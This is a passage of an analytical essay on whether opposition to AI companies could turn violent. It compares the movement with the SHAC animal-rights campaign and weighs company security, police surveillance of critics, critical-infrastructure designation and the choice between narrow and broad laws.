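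The attackers do not all come from the same movement. Lubrano also describes a German group called Vulkangruppe, which sabotaged Tesla in 2024 and this year cut off electricity to thousands of people in Berlin. The group is closer to the ALF's secret cells than anything in the American protests, but its members oppose the technological system in general, and PauseAI's code of conduct does not constrain them.

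### Does fear of extinction weaken restraint?

People who have lost a job or face a higher electricity bill want something specific, so their anger has a limit. Lundberg thinks that someone who believes a technology will end the human species has no such limit, and "almost any act can seem justified". He points to Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombing campaign against technology lasted seventeen years without any personal stake that Lundberg can identify.

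SHAC's history is evidence against a simple version of this argument. Its activists believed that a moral catastrophe was already happening in Huntingdon's laboratories, and most had nothing to gain personally by stopping it, but they did not kill anyone. People who believe the stakes are enormous can still show restraint if they also think that violence is wrong or would backfire.

SHAC gave itself three years to close Huntingdon and, when that failed, carried on for another twelve. But someone who expects AI to cause extinction within three years cannot plan to continue after that deadline, and may see slow methods as useless. The short deadline seems a better reason for concern than the size of the harm they fear.

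The size of the stakes can also make bad reasoning look like arithmetic. Suppose someone thinks an attack would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that would save 8,000 lives on average, which seems to excuse a great deal. But if the attack raised the chance by one in a million, perhaps by discrediting lawful critics or passing the work to a less careful company, 8,000 lives would be lost on average. The result depends entirely on whether violence raises or lowers the risk, which the attacker has no way to measure. SHAC's record gives little reason for optimism, since its pressure led the British state to rescue Huntingdon, and its own leaders went to prison.

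Transformer's article *The AI safety movement needs normies* notes that decades of climate warnings have not led to the violence one might expect if such messages reliably radicalised people. Climate campaigners usually talk about decades, however, so the comparison does not show how people would respond to a much shorter deadline. So far, very few of the people who fear extinction from AI have been accused of violence, so the belief is a poor guide to who is dangerous.

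### Ordinary voters or trusted experts?

One answer to impatience is a larger movement with a better chance of winning. Transformer reports that the San Francisco march in March drew at most a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. John Sherman, the podcast host who lost his job over a remark about burning down laboratories, now wants campaigners to approach parents, office workers and neighbours of data centres, and to reach the subject of extinction by "side roads". Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that AI companies will always have more money, so critics need allies who can deliver votes.

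Events after SHAC give this some support. As the campaign collapsed, activists turned to winning over the public, and younger ones who had never belonged to the militant scene became more influential. Ellefsen and Busher think this shift helped keep the movement from going underground, though fear of prison also played a large part. Lawbreaking by supporters harms a movement that needs public support, so its leaders have a practical reason to discourage it.

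Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, rejects the idea of a popular movement. He expects one to take on so many causes that it stops campaigning on extinction, which already ranks last among the public's worries about AI in a poll that Transformer cites. A march can rally people behind a halt to data centres, but a halt may not be good policy. He thinks the existing movement's best assets are its experts' credibility and the vague public support for regulation, and that a badly run mass campaign could damage both.

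This is a case for working as a moderate, an approach that succeeded with Britain's 1986 Act. Clive Hollands and his allies got most of their conditions into the law by bringing ministers detailed proposals that veterinarians could support. But they waited more than twenty years after the first official report, a pace that won't reassure people worried about AI in the next three years.

Moderates in AI also have a trust problem, because so many of them work for or with the developers. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, compared this to people deeply worried about climate change having founded the three biggest oil companies. When interviewers asked 17 prominent figures in AI safety about the field's mistakes, insularity was among the most common answers.

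A larger movement would not necessarily be more peaceful. People in AI safety condemned the attack on Altman's home, while outsiders on social media cheered it, some under their full names. An online joke takes little effort and is weak evidence of what the person would do. Still, the reaction suggests that a broad campaign would need rules as clear as PauseAI's and would have more trouble enforcing them.

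### How AI companies protect their staff

Anthropic spent $2.75 million protecting its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in 2025, more than four times his salary. It spent another $1.29 million protecting his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president. These figures come from the company's investor prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year* (Lin, 2026). The money paid for bodyguards, home surveillance and cars with drivers. Meta spent about $25 million protecting Mark Zuckerberg in the same year, so the amount is not unusual for a famous technology executive.

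Spending on executive security was growing before this year's attacks. Nearly 40% of leading American technology companies disclosed such costs in 2025, up from about 27% four years earlier, according to Il Post's *Le minacce contro le aziende di AI sono in aumento* (2026).

The threats have become more frequent, though it is hard to say by how much. Liferaft, a company that monitors threats for businesses, counted seven times as many online threats against AI executives and data centres in May as in late February. But Liferaft has a commercial interest in reporting more threats, the attack on Altman's home during that period may have raised the count, and the significance of a sevenfold rise depends on how many threats there were to begin with.

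Some of the threats had nothing to do with the dangers of AI. Lin reports that one man allegedly threatened Anthropic employees' children because he believed the company had stolen his work, and that a customer who wanted a refund wrote that he would bring his pistol to the office. In April another man entered the lobby and said that an executive was going to be killed, though Il Post reports that he claimed to be giving a warning. Security staff have to take all of these seriously, but counting them all as "anti-AI threats" makes the protest movement look more dangerous than it is.

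### When security becomes surveillance

AI industry groups also want companies and federal police to exchange more information about American citizens, as Boguslaw (2026) reports in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*. Anthropic already collects some of this information. In an earlier article, Boguslaw described a podcast in which two of the company's security managers said a monitoring service had given them an hour's notice that a protest would start early, which let them reroute an executive. The company tracks "concerning behavior" through what it calls a person-of-interest process and reports some people to the police. It has also advertised for an analyst to track global threats, among which it listed terrorism, crime and activism.

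Boguslaw calls this a "pre-crime" approach. Anthropic did not respond to his request for comment. Steering an executive around a protest harms nobody, and one word in a job advertisement is weak evidence that the company spies on lawful critics. But listing activism beside terrorism is careless at best, and activists who read the advertisement will reasonably wonder whether the company keeps files on them.

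A case from August shows how hard it can be to decide whom to report. A man told Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that he had bought a rifle and had Amodei "in his sights". The company banned him and told the police, but refused to show them the messages, citing its policy. He said afterwards that he had been joking. Reporting him was defensible, since nobody could know at the time whether he was joking, but without the messages the police had little to judge him by. A legal expert quoted in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* expects companies to report more people as hostility grows, including some who should not be targets.

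This could reduce trust in developers, as secrecy seems to have reduced trust in the laboratories. The record on animal research is unclear, though, because trust in scientists rose during the most guarded years. AI companies start with less trust, since most Americans already have a negative view of them. Amodei has called this "a crisis of trust", in which people suspect companies of "cooking up some new way to screw them over".

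Laboratories hid their scientists' names and much of what they did to the animals, often saying that both kinds of secrecy kept staff safe. AI developers can keep their engineers' addresses private and still publish the results of their model tests, because withholding those results would not protect anyone from a firebomb. The Concordat on Openness followed roughly this principle, though it came only after the worst attacks on laboratories had stopped.

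### The reports on "anti-tech extremism"

In May 2026 WIRED published a story based on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and fusion centres, where federal, state and local police share intelligence. Officials had begun using the term "anti-tech extremism", which appears in neither the FBI's nor the department's public guides to domestic extremism. The Miami Herald's *FBI flags ‘anti-tech extremism’ as AI opposition grows* quotes a New York counter-terrorism bureau's warning that a "chaotic atmosphere" around AI over the next five years could feed protests, unrest and violence.

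The reports followed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7, an order by President Trump on political violence. The Miami Herald describes the order as directed at organised political violence and a long list of "anti-American" beliefs, whereas according to WIRED's summary, reprinted in IFP's *US Law Enforcement Warns of ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Hatred Grows* (2026), it tells the Justice Department to target anyone with anti-American, anti-Christian or anti-capitalist beliefs. The difference matters to peaceful opponents of AI companies, who might easily hold anti-capitalist beliefs. The FBI says it pursues people who commit or plan crimes, not people with opinions.

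In December 2025 a fusion centre in Philadelphia warned that extremists were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centres. Sledge and Biddle (2026) report in *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* that the evidence was largely news stories and social media posts. One user had spoken of burning down data centres, but the analysts also cited a Facebook meme and references to the anti-robot crusade in the novel *Dune*. They admitted to "a lack of specific information" about any plans in the area, yet listed "disruptive First Amendment activity", meaning constitutionally protected protest, as an indicator of risk. Something similar had happened in Pennsylvania in 2010, when the governor apologised after a state contractor reported on opponents of gas drilling.

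In fairness to the analysts, two violent attacks followed within four months, though neither was on a data centre or in Philadelphia. But watching critics in general is a poor way to find an attacker. Suppose 100,000 people post angry messages about data centres and ten of them would ever attack anyone. A method that picked out nine of those ten and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else would be far better than any the police are likely to have. It would still flag about 1,000 harmless people, so fewer than one in a hundred people on the list would be dangerous. A search for explicit threats would give a shorter list, and it might have turned up Moreno-Gama's reported interview about copying Mangione.

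Monitoring can also discourage people who have done nothing wrong. WIRED found that police or officials had removed or arrested speakers at data centre hearings in at least six states. Some of those speakers may have been disrupting the meeting, but a public hearing is the right place for worried neighbours to raise their concerns.

### Should AI count as critical infrastructure?

American governments label systems such as dams, nuclear plants and hospitals "critical infrastructure" because their failure would endanger the country. The label brings federal coordination and security standards. Data centres did not have it in June, and American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) complained that this left no federal agency responsible for leading the response to an attack on them.

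In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy group, asked the president to extend the critical infrastructure label to AI. According to CyberScoop, the proposal covers key models and companies and the industries that support them. The group argues that hospitals, banks and factories increasingly rely on the same AI systems, so one attack could disable several industries at once. Its press release, Justice's *ARI Calls for AI to be Designated as Critical Infrastructure*, says AI companies would have to report incidents to the government.

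Boguslaw's unnamed sources told him that the label would mainly increase surveillance of individual critics, but the group's published argument is about attacks on AI systems, not protesters. The label would not in itself make any protest a crime. It could make it easier for companies and police to share information about people, though, and a later law might rely on it. In Britain, ministers added animal laboratories to their list of protected infrastructure this year without a new act of Parliament, and they could presumably add data centres in the same way.

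Critics of AI might support the compulsory incident reports and security standards in this proposal, since many have asked for them. Congress could require both without giving companies any new access to police intelligence.

### Narrow laws or wide ones

Prosecutors did not need a special law to charge Moreno-Gama, because attempted murder and arson were already crimes. This is the simplest argument for narrow laws that punish threats, stalking and damage regardless of the victim. Such laws protect a councillor in Indianapolis as well as an executive in San Francisco, and would also protect an activist who receives threats from the other side. Sentences under them depend on what the defendant did, whereas under the AETA a sentence can rise with the profits a company loses.

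The argument for wider laws is that SHAC divided its work in a way that made it hard to prove a serious crime against the organisers. Laws like SOCPA were meant to solve this problem. A campaign that copied SHAC's method could put pressure on an AI developer's builders, insurers and landlords, who would have little reason to resist.

The main British prosecution of SHAC's leaders used an old offence, blackmail. Earlier, the police had mostly lacked a national picture, which they got when they set up a special unit in 2004. Lundberg sees the same weakness in the United States now, where local police treat the Indianapolis shooting as an isolated crime and federal prosecutors deal separately with the attack on Altman. He wants the police and prosecutors to share information, without a new agency. That seems a less drastic remedy than a new offence, provided they share information about crimes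 and not about opinions.

If a secret campaign against developers' partners began, the case for a wider law would be stronger. SOCPA lets ministers extend its protections to another industry only after a series of attacks on it, which is a useful safeguard. A legislature that wanted to protect AI companies could adopt the same condition. It would then have to point to attacks before restricting protest.

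Lubrano wants governments to protect likely targets and break up violent networks, but he warns against using security measures on people who want regulation or are worried about their jobs. He argues that framing their concerns as a threat "only amplifies the narratives of the most radical factions". The SHAC interviews give him some support, since activists said that arrests for shouting had made harsher tactics seem reasonable. They also give some support to the police, because fear of prison was one of the main reasons activists gave up militancy. Arrests for protesting may have embittered people while sentences for blackmail and arson deterred them, but there are too few interviews to prove this.

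Lubrano's least controversial proposal is to give power grids and data centres enough spare capacity that no single act of sabotage can bring them down. This requires no surveillance, and saboteurs have less reason to try if they know an attack won't cause an outage. Huntingdon survived in much the same way, by finding another lender whenever it lost one.
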